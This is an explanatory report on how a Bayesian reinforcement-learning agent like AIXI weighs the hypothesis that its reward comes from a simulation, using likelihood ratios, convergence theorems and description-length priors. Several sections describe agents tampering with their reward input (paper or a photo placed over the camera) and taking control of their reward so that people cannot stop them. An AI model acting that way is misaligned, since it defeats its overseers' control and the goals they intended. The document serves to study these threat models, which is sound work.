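# How much weight a Bayesian agent gives to the hypothesis that its reward comes from inside a simulation

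## The agent, its world-models and the hypothesis in question

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns from a numerical reward. The program, or agent, takes an action, receives an observation and a reward, and chooses its next action to collect as much reward as it can. A Bayesian agent does this by keeping a set of hypotheses about how its surroundings respond to its actions and shifting probability among them as evidence comes in. A large enough set includes some strange hypotheses, among them a family in which the agent's actions play out inside a computer simulation and its reward comes from a simulated person or camera. Research on how much probability such an agent gives to this family, and whether the amount ever changes what the agent does, has mostly been theoretical work on idealised agents with unlimited computing power.

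*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) sets out the standard framework. At each timestep the agent takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. The history is the sequence of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A *world-model* is a hypothesis that takes the history and the next action and returns a probability for each possible next observation and reward. These probabilities can depend on the whole history, so a hypothesis in which the surroundings behave one way for ten years and another way afterwards is also a valid world-model. The *model class* is the set of all world-models to which the agent gives some weight.

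Before any data, each world-model ν in the model class M has a *prior weight* w(ν). These weights are all positive and sum to one. After a history h, Bayes' rule turns the prior weight into a *posterior weight*:

$$w(\nu \mid h) = \frac{w(\nu)\,P_\nu(h)}{\sum_{\nu' \in \mathcal{M}} w(\nu')\,P_{\nu'}(h)}$$

Here P_ν(h) is the probability of the history if ν is correct. The agent's policy multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so it cancels. Suppose two world-models each have a prior weight of one half, and a reward of 1 has probability 0.8 under the first and 0.4 under the second. After the agent receives that reward, the posterior weights are two thirds and one third. If the probability were 0.8 under both, the weights would stay at one half no matter how many times this was repeated.

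An agent can plan with these weights in two ways. It can use the *Bayes mixture*, which is the average of all the world-models' predictions, weighted by their posterior weights. Or it can use the *most probable model* (in the literature, the maximum a posteriori or MAP model), which is the single world-model with the highest posterior weight. If one world-model has 30% of the weight and the other 70% is spread thinly over thousands of others, an agent that plans with the most probable model uses only the first, whereas one that plans with the mixture uses them all. In both cases, the agent looks for the policy (a rule for choosing an action given any history) with the highest expected total reward over its planning period.

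None of this helps much if the model class leaves out the true environment, the distribution from which observations and rewards in fact come. Bayes' rule only multiplies, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero. Cohen and colleagues therefore assume in their proofs that the true environment has some prior weight. Given that, the agent's predictions about the consequences of the actions it actually takes approach the true probabilities. But the true environment includes whoever provides the reward, with a brain, a past and opinions, and no designer can write that down in advance. The solution is to use a very general model class, such as all computable functions. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their agent would have to simulate the entire world alongside a great many others, which makes it hopelessly intractable. A class that requires only computability also includes worlds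 with simulations in them.

### The universal prior and AIXI

An infinite class of hypotheses needs a rule for dividing up the prior weight, because infinitely many hypotheses cannot all have the same positive share. Ray Solomonoff's *universal prior*, from the 1960s, assigns weight by *description length*, the number of bits in the program that specifies a hypothesis on a chosen universal computer (one that can run any program). Each extra bit halves the prior weight, so a hypothesis that needs ten more bits than its rival starts with about a thousandth of its rival's weight. The length depends on the choice of computer. Translating from one computer to another adds only a fixed number of bits, but that number may be large.

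Marcus Hutter's AIXI is the agent that results from joining this prior to perfect planning. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give its rule for choosing the action at step k, where m is the last step:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \dots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1 \dots a_m)=o_1r_1 \dots o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. U is the universal computer and q is a program of length ℓ(q). The last sum includes every program that outputs exactly the given observations and rewards when it receives the actions as input, and it weights each program by 2^(−ℓ(q)). Programs whose output conflicts with the history drop out, which is Bayes' rule for deterministic hypotheses. The square bracket contains the total reward from now to the end. On the left, maximising over actions alternates with summing over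 what the environment might send back, because the agent chooses its actions but not the environment's responses.

Demski and Garrabrant compare such an agent to a person playing a video game, who is outside the game, sees it only through the screen, acts on it only through the controller, and can hold every possible game in mind. AIXI is likewise outside its environment and interacts with it through fixed input and output channels. AIXI is also uncomputable, although every environment it considers is computable. A physical machine, by contrast, is smaller than the world that contains it and cannot store even one exact model of that world, so the theorems do not apply to it as they stand.

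The fixed channels are the important feature for the simulation hypothesis. The agent receives numbers on the reward channel, but the formula does not specify what produces them. Any program that outputs the right numbers is a possible explanation of their source.

### A room with an operator

Our running example is adapted from a setting that Cohen and colleagues describe. The agent runs on a computer in a room, and an operator sits in front of it. Each action is a short text that appears on the screen. The operator reads it, types a reply, and then types a number between 0 and 1, which is the reward. For tasks that a machine can grade, an automatic scorer can take the operator's place. We add a camera above the screen. Its picture of the room is part of the observation, and the scorer can use it when the operator is absent.

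A world-model of this room has two parts. One describes how the world develops: physics, the room, the operator's habits, and the effects of what the agent prints. The other, the *output rule* (sometimes called a bridge rule), picks out which events in the modelled world are the agent's observations and rewards. Under the *base-world hypothesis*, the world is the ordinary physical one, and the output rule picks out events at the physical camera and keyboard. Cohen and colleagues expect a hypothesis like this to dominate AIXI's weights eventually, since reward in their example depends on "which key is pressed on a certain computer".

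Two world-models can differ only in their output rule. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a world-model in which the reward is the number stored in the computer's memory, rather than the number the operator gave. As long as nobody has tampered with the memory, the two numbers are the same, and both world-models can fit the whole history perfectly. Their predictions differ only for a plan to alter the memory cell.

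The *simulated-reward hypothesis* moves the source of the reward further away. Stated in full, it is a world-model on which

- there is an outer world, with physics that may or may not resemble ours, and in it a machine runs a program that computes a room with an operator, a screen, a keyboard and a camera;
- the agent's text appears on the computed screen and takes effect in the computed room;
- the observation is what the computed camera and keyboard deliver, and the reward is the number that the computed operator enters (or that the computed scorer derives from the camera);
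- for the actions taken so far, the probabilities of all this agree, exactly or very nearly, with those on the base-world hypothesis.

The *departure* is the first moment when the agreement fails. It may happen on a set date or only after a certain kind of action, and in some versions it never happens.

A similar idea was circulating before the 2021 paper. Cohen (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, put an earlier version of the design up for criticism on a forum and offered prizes for good comments. The largest, $120, went to Wei Dai for a point about simulated aliens that predict accurately. The computation needed to simulate quantum physics on a classical computer may grow exponentially. Dai worried that the world-model with the highest posterior weight might therefore be an alien superintelligence that predicts the operator by faster methods and at some point makes the agent print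 something to manipulate him. Cohen replied by recasting the case as a simple random world, something like Conway's Game of Life (a grid of cells that change by a few fixed rules), where life evolves, recognises the channel through which the agent's data leave that world, and takes control of it.

In both versions, somebody inside the modelled world decides what the agent observes and how much reward it gets. Neither version requires a simulated operator, because an alien could predict the operator's keystrokes without simulating the person who makes them. The hypothesis as stated above adds a simulated room containing an operator whom the agent's text can reach.

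### Two senses of "simulation"

In one sense of the word, every computable world-model is a simulation, because it is a program that the agent could run to predict what will happen next. This includes the base-world hypothesis, and it is the sense in which Cohen and colleagues' agent has to simulate the entire world. The fact that AIXI's hypotheses are all programs is therefore no evidence that AIXI gives weight to living in a computer.

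The other sense concerns what the program describes. On the base-world hypothesis, the program computes physics and reads the reward off a keyboard. On the simulated-reward hypothesis, it computes an outer world, finds a machine in that world, and reads the reward off a keyboard that exists only as a pattern in the machine's memory. The machine's computation is a second, inner layer, and only this layer contains the room. From here on, "simulation" means this inner layer.

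A program need not contain anything that a human reader would recognise as a keyboard, so Cohen and colleagues treat world-models as black boxes and classify them by their behaviour. A world-model *models* a feature of the real world with its reward output if, under every possible sequence of actions, the predicted reward has the same distribution as the feature. Suppose the base-world hypothesis is true, and consider a simulation that never departs from it, whatever the agent does. By this test, the simulation's reward output also models the number on the physical keyboard, and an agent would choose the same actions on either hypothesis, even though the two programs work differently. The simulated-reward hypothesis therefore makes a practical difference only if some course of action, possibly one the agent has never tried, leads to different rewards under the two hypotheses.

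Where such differences might lie depends on how much the inner layer contains. A simulation of only the room, the operator and some stand-in for everything else has far less to track than a simulation of a planet. But the operator talks about the news each morning, so the text he types depends on events outside the room. Cohen and colleagues note that a sufficiently advanced agent would infer an outside world without observing it, and a room-only simulation has to supply the evidence for that inference. A participant in the 2019 discussion added that the operator thinks about what he will do after he leaves, so predicting him well seems to require some account of what happens then. A room-only simulation could also fail if, for example, the agent asked the operator to go out, carry out an experiment and report the result. The simulation would then have to include a made-up result or compute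 much more than a room.

A simulation of a whole world has no such boundary at the door. It also computes the laboratory where the experiment takes place and the result the operator brings back. Any departure from how the real world behaves would have to come from elsewhere, such as an error in the copied physics or a decision by whoever runs the machine. The programs that specify the two kinds of simulation must therefore do different things, and different actions would expose each kind.

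### Why the source of the reward matters

A reward maximiser aims for a high number on the reward channel. It doesn't value the task or the operator's approval for its own sake, and the task is a means to reward only while the operator makes reward depend on it. Cohen and colleagues conclude that if some policy would let AIXI take control of its own reward and hold the number at its maximum, AIXI would find that policy and carry it out.

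What the agent would have to take over depends on its world-models. If the reward is the number on the physical keyboard, the agent gains by controlling the keyboard, which means controlling the room and anyone who might interfere. If the reward is the stored number, the agent gains by controlling the memory cell that holds it. On a simulated-reward hypothesis, seizing the keyboard brings reward only if the simulation computes the seizure and keeps giving reward afterwards. The people or machines in the outer world might instead stop the run or reward restraint. Under Cohen and colleagues' definition of modelling, when a world-model's reward output models some feature, maximising reward within that world-model is the same as maximising that feature in the real world. The part of the world the agent has reason to interfere with therefore depends on the weight it gives each hypothesis.

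Four things can change the weight the agent gives to the simulation hypothesis, and the most basic is the prior. It depends on how the length of a short program for an outer world, plus the bits needed to find the right machine in it, compares with the length of the program for our own physics, plus the bits needed to find the keyboard.

The number of copies may also matter if one outer world contains many machines running the same room. Demski and Garrabrant observe that an environment much larger than the agent might contain other copies of it, in which case there is no longer a clean channel between agent and world. In the 2019 discussion, Cohen granted that one could construct a world-model in which the agent receives the reward of a randomly sampled instance of its own program. He added that the history would rule this model out if two instances ever received different observations or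 rewards.

The simulators' aims affect the weight of the simulation hypothesis because they affect which rooms get simulated, how carefully, and for how long. Simulators who want to influence the agent have a motive to match its data closely and to choose when the simulation stops matching them, whereas someone who runs the room out of curiosity has no particular motive to do either.

The last of the four, fidelity, is the only one that the agent's experience tests directly. A simulated-reward hypothesis loses weight relative to the base-world hypothesis whenever it gives a lower probability to what the agent then observes. But experience never tests predictions about actions the agent doesn't take, as Cohen points out in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* in reply to a critic who expected bad world-models to lose out over time.

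## Why the agent's observations may not rule the hypothesis out

Each reply the operator types can give the agent a little evidence about whether the operator is a person in a physical room or part of a computation. Under Bayes' rule, a reply favors one hypothesis only if it is more likely under that hypothesis than under the other. Replies can therefore provide strong evidence against a sloppy simulation, but they provide none against an exact one, because it would produce the same replies with the same probability as a physical operator.

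### The odds between two world-models

Let β be the base-world hypothesis and σ one particular simulated-reward hypothesis. At step k the agent takes action a_k and receives e_k, which is an observation together with a reward, and h_{<k} is everything that came before. The two posterior weights have the same denominator, so dividing one by the other removes it. The probability of a whole history is the product of the probabilities of its steps, which leaves

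$$\frac{w(\sigma\mid h_{1:t})}{w(\beta\mid h_{1:t})}=\frac{w(\sigma)}{w(\beta)}\times\prod_{k=1}^{t}\frac{\sigma(e_k\mid h_{<k},a_k)}{\beta(e_k\mid h_{<k},a_k)}$$

The fraction before the product is the prior odds. Each factor in the product is a likelihood ratio, which is the probability σ assigned to what the agent just received divided by the probability β assigned to it. A factor below 1 moves the odds towards the base world.

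If the two hypotheses agree at every step, every factor is 1, so the product stays 1 however long the history grows. Prior odds of 1 to 1,000 are still 1 to 1,000 after ten billion steps. As experience eliminates many other world-models, the combined weight of σ and β may rise from a tiny fraction to nearly all of the total, but σ will still have a thousandth of β's weight.

The agent can't expect more observation to settle the matter in a particular direction, either. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), includes a proof that a posterior weight is a martingale under the Bayes mixture, which means that its expected future value equals its present value. An agent that gives σ a weight of 0.1% today must, on average over the futures it considers possible, expect to give it 0.1% a year from now. The weight does converge with probability one, but nothing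 forces the limit to be zero. (The thesis proves this for sequences of data. It carries over to an agent with a fixed policy, whose history is a random sequence like any other.)

### What imperfect fidelity costs

Now let the simulation make mistakes. On σ, the picture from the computed camera has a 1 in 10,000 chance at each step of flickering in a way that could never happen on β. At every step without a flicker, σ gave the actual observation only 0.9999 times the probability that β gave it. After 100,000 steps without a flicker, the product is

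$$0.9999^{100{,}000}\approx e^{-10}\approx 0.000045$$

The agent has seen no flickers in all this time, which has reduced σ's weight as much as 14 extra bits of description length would have. After a million steps, the absence of flickers multiplies σ's weight by about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

The error rate can vary from step to step. If the chance of a visible error at step k is ε_k, always less than 1, then as long as no error appears, the share of its original weight that σ keeps, relative to β, is the product of the terms (1 − ε_k) so far. The limit of this product is above zero exactly when the sum of the ε_k, which is the expected number of visible errors over an unending run, is finite. The table gives this share after an error-free history.

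| Chance of a visible error at step k | After 1,000 steps | After 100,000 steps | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/10,000 | 0.90 | 0.000045 | 0 |
| 1/(k+1) | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0 |
| 1/(k+1)² | 0.5005 | 0.500005 | 0.5 |

In the third row, errors become rarer over time, but too slowly to keep the observations from ruling the hypothesis out. In the last row, the expected number of errors is about 0.64, and the hypothesis permanently keeps half of its relative weight.

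The model class includes outer machines that fail at a steady rate, as physical computers do (the second row), and outer machines that never fail, since a program can describe either. Suppose that all simulated-reward hypotheses together start with 1% of the weight of the base world, and that a thousandth of this 1% belongs to versions that never err. A long history without visible faults reduces the family's weight to one part in 100,000 of the base world's, but can't reduce it any further. The remaining hypotheses are the most faithful ones, so the agent's opinion of *how good* a simulation it might be in changes much more than the odds alone suggest.

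An error can also be statistical, with no single observation that looks wrong. Leike's thesis has an example with two biased coins that fits the operator's marks. Suppose the physical operator gives full marks two thirds of the time and the simulated one a third of the time. Any finite run of marks is possible under both hypotheses. If the base world is real, though, σ loses a third of a bit per mark on average, so after 30 marks its weight has typically fallen by a factor of about a thousand. If the rates are instead 67% and 66%, the same loss takes about 31,000 marks, and the weight keeps falling afterwards.

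*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* also gives a general criterion that covers both the flickers and the marks. If the base world is real, σ almost surely keeps a share above zero if and only if every event with probability zero under σ also has probability zero under β. These events include facts about the whole infinite run. For example, the event that full marks make up two thirds of all marks in the long run has probability one under the physical operator and zero under the simulated one, which is enough to drive σ's share to zero.

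A simulation that copies the base world perfectly until step T and only then departs from it loses no weight before T, because all its factors up to then are 1. Its prior weight is lower, however, because its program has to specify T, which takes about 30 bits for an arbitrary number below a billion. Round numbers take fewer bits, so a departure at exactly step one billion may reduce the prior weight much less. As the history grows, the hypotheses whose departure steps have passed drop out. The combined weight of those whose departure steps are still to come shrinks towards zero, since all the prior weights together sum to one, but it doesn't reach zero at any finite step. If the simulators instead decided at random, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of departing at each step, the hypothesis would lose weight just as the flickering simulation does.

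Some hypotheses need no date at all, because the departure waits for a certain action. They lose nothing until the agent takes it.

### What the convergence theorems guarantee

Well-known theorems show that a Bayesian learner finds the truth, which might seem to contradict all this. The strongest is the merging-of-opinions theorem, which David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. Applied to a Bayes mixture that gives the true environment some prior weight, it guarantees that the mixture's probabilities for future events almost surely approach the true ones, uniformly over all events, including those that concern the whole infinite future. Leike's thesis illustrates this with the question of whether all ravens are black. If they are, the mixture's probability for that statement approaches one, although the learner only ever sees finitely many ravens. Hutter proved a matching result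 for prediction by minimum description length, which uses the single model that minimizes the number of bits needed to encode the model plus the data. In a Bayesian reading, that is the most probable model.

In a deterministic environment, the learner can make only a limited number of wrong predictions. Whenever the outcome the mixture rates most probable fails to occur, the mixture had given the actual outcome a probability of at most one half, so the weight of the true environment at least doubles. Because a weight can't exceed one, a learner that gives the true environment a starting weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ will make at most 1,000 wrong predictions in total.

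These results imply that if the base world is real, the combined weight of all hypotheses under which the agent would probably see something different along its actual path must go to zero. This includes simulations that would visibly diverge from the base world on a set date. But the theorem doesn't limit how long this convergence takes. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), Hutter called it good news for AIXI that convergence holds even for an unbounded planning horizon, but added that it can be slow. He conjectured that it would be reasonably fast when the horizon grows slowly.

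The guarantee covers only the agent's actual path. According to *AIXIjs* (2017), which accompanies a software demonstration of such agents, AIXI learns in the limit the true value of the policy it follows (on-policy convergence), but it does not always become optimal. For any model class that includes all computable environments, there is an environment in which a Bayes-optimal agent keeps falling short of the best policy. At some point the agent judges that its current policy is good enough and that further exploration isn't worth the expected loss of reward, and after that it doesn't correct its errors about the alternatives.

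Under one simulated-reward hypothesis, the simulators permanently stop all reward if the agent prints the word "simulation". An agent that gives this hypothesis enough weight never prints the word, so it never finds out that nothing would have happened in the base world. Its forecasts of its own reward stay accurate, consistent with the theorems, while the hypothesis keeps its posterior weight. How much weight is enough depends on the prior, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) restates the known result that a badly chosen universal prior can keep AIXI from ever converging to optimal behaviour. Extra exploration helps. One remedy the paper mentions is Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one world-model at random according to the posterior weights and acts for a while as if that model were true.

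The theorems also don't determine where the reward comes from, because they compare only the probabilities of observations and rewards. A good record of predictions is even less informative, because a learner with the wrong probabilities can have one too. In an example from Leike's thesis, a process produces a 1 a third of the time, but a learner believes the figure is a quarter. Both the learner and somebody who knows the true figure always bet on 0, so they make the same number of mistakes.

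### The box, the camera and the piece of paper

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) describes a similar ambiguity, between a signal and what the signal is about. It concludes that an idealised agent that learns about its goal from observations "can never disambiguate the message from the referent". For example, people might send a large reward to show that they are satisfied with some feature of the world. The agent may decide that they were satisfied because the reward was sent, and no observation refutes this.

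In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen starts his explanation with a magic box that displays an always accurate number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. Assuming such a box removes the separate problem that people might misjudge the state of the world. A camera points at the box, a program reads the digits in the picture, and the agent receives the result as its reward.

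Two world-models now fit the agent's whole history equally well. In the *distal model*, the reward is the number the box displays. In the *proximal model*, it is the number the camera captures, which is closer to the agent's own computation. The camera has always captured the number the box displayed, so every likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at their prior value. Other models place the reward even closer to that computation. In one, for instance, the reward is whatever travels down the wire after the program has read the digits.

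The agent can test the distal model against the proximal one by putting a piece of paper with another number on it between the box and the camera. Suppose it has thought the distal model 1,000 times as probable as the proximal one. The box shows 0.4, the paper shows 1, and the reward is 1. If that reward had only a one-in-a-million chance under the distal model but was nearly certain under the proximal one, this single trial shifts the odds to 1,000 to 1 for the proximal model. *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, a short article by Cohen and Hutter in The Conversation, describes how the agent will remember a reward that matched the camera and not the box, and will go on to maximise what the camera sees.

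The agent can run a decisive experiment even though it can "never" tell message from referent, because the experiment works in only one direction. All reward passes through the camera, so a trial in which the box and the camera disagree will always count against the box. No trial could show the agent that the box was what mattered, even if the designers intended it to be. In the example of the room with the operator, the agent could run the same trial on the automatic scorer that relies on the camera. *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the University of Oxford's summary of the 2022 paper, describes the agent gluing a printed photograph of a smiling person onto its camera.

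### The assumptions, and what critics have said about them

Cohen sets out the argument's assumptions in the interview. An advanced agent has to be at least as good as people at thinking up hypotheses about where its reward comes from. It has to plan rationally under uncertainty, and therefore understand the value of information. The distal model must not start out vastly more plausible than the proximal one, and the agent must give up little to run the experiment. For the agent to then secure its reward on a large scale, doing so must be possible and people must be unable to stop it, though these last two conditions concern what the agent can do more than what it believes.

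Suppose the agent gives the proximal model a probability of 1 in 1,000, has a million steps ahead of it, and would gain 0.3 units of reward per step by controlling the camera if that model is right. Testing the model is then worth about 300 units in expectation, while running the test might lose the agent one or two. At the other extreme, Cohen describes an agent that would be foolish to test anything, because it considers one hypothesis a billion times likelier than the other and cares only about its next five rewards. He doesn't think agents will inevitably plan rationally enough to weigh the value of a test, and says he has designed one that doesn't, but he expects ordinary progress to produce such planning unless someone makes a special effort to prevent it.

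The weakest point is the assumption about initial plausibility, and Cohen gives a case where it fails. A chess program could believe that it gets reward for winning at chess, or that it is on Earth, where a computer runs a chess game and issues reward when its records show a win. The second model is far more complicated, and it is hard to see how the program could test it, since it can only move pieces. Cohen expects a rational agent to take the first model for granted.

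The chess program's game takes place inside a computer, and its reward is read from that computed game, so the simulated-reward hypothesis is true for this program. The program still gives the hypothesis almost no weight, because the history fits both models and the simpler one had a much higher prior probability. When experience can't change the prior odds, an agent may give the hypothesis too much weight or too little.

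Cohen thinks the gap is much smaller for an agent with broad tasks in the real world. Such an agent has to understand cameras and computers anyway, so making the reward depend on the camera adds little complexity to its model. One of the podcast's hosts suggested showing the agent some paper trials in advance and telling it that those rewards don't count. Cohen answered that the message "this doesn't count" also has to reach the agent by some physical route, such as a button. The proximal model then becomes "the reward is what the camera sees, as long as nobody has pressed the button", which is slightly longer but still fits the agent's observations. He left open the possibility that designers could add enough of these complications that the agent no longer considers the proximal model at all, and he wanted to see people try.

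Other critics question whether an agent of this kind would care about its reward. The interview discusses Alex Turner's post "Reward is not the optimization target" and a follow-up to it. According to these posts, reward selects among policies during training and need not be anything the resulting agent seeks, just as a breeder can keep the best performer from each litter of dogs without any dog learning that there is a competition. Cohen replied that an agent that has to succeed at one unfamiliar video game after another must treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence of what it should do, and that it can interfere with that observation whether or not anybody calls it reward. He also doubted that a system could collect reward far better than any person without trying to. He saw no real disagreement about chess, because he thought that saying a program "just wants to win"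 and saying it is certain that reward comes from winning describe the same strong built-in bias.

The first answer is reasonable but incomplete, because knowing where a signal comes from is different from wanting the signal. People who play chess for rating points know which database holds their rating, but most of them have no wish to break into it. The host raised a related case with Cohen, that evolution selected humans for reproductive success but few of them pursue it as such. Cohen replied that evolution is a slow and crude optimiser, and that future learning algorithms will be much quicker to discard policies that don't maximise reward. That is a forecast about training methods, and the argument about the box doesn't establish it. This dispute doesn't affect the agent in this report, however, since AIXI and its relatives maximise expected reward by definition.

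An agent that learns the wrong goal from ambiguous training has a similar problem. In one example from the interview, the agent should collect a star that is always at the right-hand edge of the screen, so "get the star" and "go right" earn the same reward. When the star moves, an agent that has become sure of one reading may be stuck with the wrong one. Cohen thinks a rational agent would keep both readings in mind, try the more likely one and correct itself at once from the reward. That works if the agent still sees the reward and does something that would earn different rewards under the two readings.

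### Could the agent test whether its operator is simulated?

The trick with the paper can't test the simulated-reward hypothesis, because a simulated room has its own box, camera and wire, and simulated paper in front of the simulated camera changes the reward just as real paper would. The agent can put paper between the box and the camera because it can reach both, but it can't put anything between a physical room and a simulated copy of that room. At most, it can look for a question that a simulated operator would probably answer differently from a real one.

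A simulation that covers only the room is the easiest to detect. The agent can ask the operator to read out a passage from a book on the shelf, then ask for the same passage a month later. A simulation that makes up such details on demand has to store them all and keep them consistent, and each request is another chance for it to contradict itself. If a room-only simulation has a 5% chance of contradicting itself on each such question and the base world has almost none, 100 consistent answers reduce the simulation's relative weight to about 0.6% of what it was.

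Testing for limits on computing power may not rule out a simulation either, because the universal prior counts only the length of a program and ignores how long it runs. Wei Dai's worry about exponential cost, from the 2019 discussion, suggests one such test. If quantum computers become powerful enough, the agent could ask the operator to factor a number that no known classical method could handle, then check the answer by multiplying the factors. A simulation on a classical machine with limited computing resources would have trouble producing the right answer, but one that ran for long enough could do it. An outer machine that needs a trillion years to compute one second of the room has the same prior weight as a fast one with an equally short program. The agent wouldn't notice the wait, because the clock in the simulated room runs only as fast as the computation does.

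The agent can also check the operator's habits, such as how often he gives full marks, how his typing slows down in the afternoon, and what he forgets. This can reveal a simulated operator who is only roughly accurate, but as slowly as in the 66% and 67% example. The agent can also try something it has never done before, in case a hidden condition makes the simulation depart from the real world. Such a test may use a lot of resources, and the agent will never have time to try every action.

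A failed test would not prove that the agent is in a simulation. If the factors don't multiply to the right number, the operator may have mistyped a digit. If the passage from the book has changed, he may have picked up another edition. Ordinary mistakes are fairly probable under the base-world hypothesis, so a failure raises the odds of σ only to the extent that σ makes that particular mistake more likely than the base-world hypothesis does. The agent would want to repeat the test and look for failures that a tired person wouldn't produce.

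An exact simulation passes all of these tests, because it gives each possible answer the same probability as the base world does. The book has the same text a month later, the factors are correct, and the operator forgets what the physical operator would forget. Outside help makes no difference, because the simulation computes the helpers too. A simulation that is exact until some future trigger passes every test the agent runs before the trigger. In both cases, the test results don't change the agent's prior odds between the simulation and the base world.

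## What prior weight a simulated world receives

When a simulation reproduces everything the agent has seen, the odds between that simulation and the base world stay where the prior put them. Under the universal prior, those odds depend on how many bits each hypothesis takes to write down. If ℓ(σ) is the length of the shortest program for the simulated-reward hypothesis and ℓ(β) the length of the shortest program for the base world, then roughly

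$$\frac{w(\sigma)}{w(\beta)} \approx 2^{-(\ell(\sigma)-\ell(\beta))}$$

The formula is only approximate because longer programs can specify the same hypothesis, and their weights add to its total. Nobody knows either length, but both programs need certain parts, and comparing them part by part shows where one could be shorter.

### The parts of each program

The base-world program needs the laws of physics, the starting conditions of the universe, and an output rule that finds the agent's camera and keyboard. The program computes every star and dust cloud, and nothing in the laws of physics singles out the room where the agent's data come from. If the output rule numbered the stars, of which the observable universe has at least 10²², it would need about 73 bits to specify the sun. It would also need a date, a place on Earth's surface, and a way to turn key presses into numbers between 0 and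 1.

The simulated-reward program needs the laws and starting conditions of the outer world, a rule for locating the simulating machine there, and a rule for reading the agent's observations and rewards from that machine. It may not need to state our physics separately, because the outer world can produce the simulation, just as our physics produced chess programs even though the rules of chess are not among its laws. But if the outer world contains simulations of many different universes, the program has to single out one with our laws. In the worst case, that takes as many bits as stating those laws directly.

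*Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025) quotes a comparison of this kind by Wei Dai. (The title refers to Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who argued that the universal prior gives a good deal of weight to worlds whose inhabitants run simulations in order to influence whoever uses the prior.) Dai assumed that both worlds obey the same laws P and differ only in their starting conditions, I_β and I_σ. Write R_β and R_σ for the two output rules, and K(x | y) for the length of the shortest program that produces x when given y. The two lengths are then

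$$\begin{aligned}\ell(\beta) &= K(P) + K(I_\beta \mid P) + K(R_\beta \mid P, I_\beta)\\ \ell(\sigma) &= K(P) + K(I_\sigma \mid P) + K(R_\sigma \mid P, I_\sigma)\end{aligned}$$

The laws add the same length to both programs, so the comparison depends on their starting conditions and output rules. Dai argued that these add up to nearly the same length in each program. His argument works only if the simulating civilisation and its machines develop from the starting conditions, because a program that had to describe them piece by piece would be far longer.

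### Where a simulation could save bits

The outer world's laws might be simpler than ours. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) points out that a program that runs that world and finds a person inside its simulation of our universe may then be shorter than one that computes our universe directly. In the Game of Life, an extreme case, the only laws are that a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. Yet its patterns can carry out any computation, including, in principle, a simulation of our physics. The simulation would be extremely slow, but running time doesn't affect its prior weight.

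An outer world with simple laws gains an advantage only if it produces the room in places that a short rule can specify. For example, a very short program can run every possible program in turn, a few steps of each at a time, so our world is somewhere in its output. But the output rule then has to include the number of the right program, which is about as long as the program for our world would have been, so the full description is no shorter. Similarly, a universe may be so large that a copy of the room arises somewhere by chance, but specifying the location of that copy takes about as many bits as describing the room itself.

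A short output rule may exist if someone in the outer world runs simulations on purpose. According to *Changing my mind*, simulators who want to influence decisions would simulate only decision-makers, so a rule that locates their machines needs little more information to locate an observer. The base-world output rule lacks this shortcut, and it takes extra bits to distinguish a camera attached to a robot from the inside of a star.

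The post likens this to an argument for God that might tempt someone who thinks the mind is separate from the physical world. According to that argument, being a thinking being and not a rock is surprising unless a thinking being made the world and took an interest in you. The author used to think the universal prior was immune to such arguments, but now thinks it is more vulnerable to them than we are. We know that anything that reasons about the universe is part of it, so we aren't surprised to find our senses attached to a brain. The universal prior doesn't include this expectation, so the base-world hypothesis needs bits to specify that connection.

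According to the post, however, a simulation wouldn't beat the base world by a large margin even if every other consideration favoured it. Suppose the outer laws really were a very short way to specify what an intelligent being is. The base-world output rule could then include those laws, compute what evolves under them, and use the result to recognise intelligent beings in our own world. Finding the agent in the base world therefore can't take many more bits than specifying the outer laws.

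The simulation hypothesis also depends on several other conditions. Intelligent life must arise in the outer world without being written into the program, because the bits needed to write it in could instead be used to locate the agent in our world. It must also arise fairly early, a condition that the post credits to Abram Demski. Specifying an arbitrary time step among the first 10⁶⁰ takes about 200 bits, so a civilisation that appears very late may take too many bits to locate. The base-world hypothesis must specify a date too, but the base world is only about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old, so a date to the nearest second takes only 59 bits. The outer world also needs enough computing power for the simulations and inhabitants who want to run them.

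### An example with invented numbers

The table gives made-up lengths, in bits, for the base world and three simulations, A, B and C. B has the same laws as A, but the machine that simulates it is easier to find. C has simpler laws.

| Part of the program | Base world | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting conditions | 500 | 430 | 430 | 400 |
| Finding the simulating machine | 0 | 150 | 140 | 150 |
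| Finding the agent's inputs | 300 | 240 | 240 | 240 |
| Total | 800 | 820 | 810 | 790 |
| Odds against the base world | | 1 to 1,048,576 | 1 to 1,024 | 1,024 to 1 |

Simulation A needs 20 more bits than the base world, so its odds against the base world are about one in a million. B is 10 bits shorter than A, which multiplies the odds by 1,024, to about one in a thousand. C is 30 bits shorter than A, and therefore 10 bits shorter than the base world, so an agent that considered only C and the base world would be 99.9% confident that it was in the simulation.

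The weight of the simulation depends on the difference in length between the programs for A and C, which is less than 4%. Both lengths are very uncertain. Estimating the length of an 800-bit program to within 5% would be remarkably accurate, yet an error of 40 bits changes the odds by a factor of a trillion.

Finding the single best simulation is not enough either. A thousand distinct simulated-reward hypotheses, each 30 bits longer than the base world, together have about as much weight as A alone. A complete total would have to include every outer world that could produce the room, and nobody has thought of most of them.

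### The choice of universal machine

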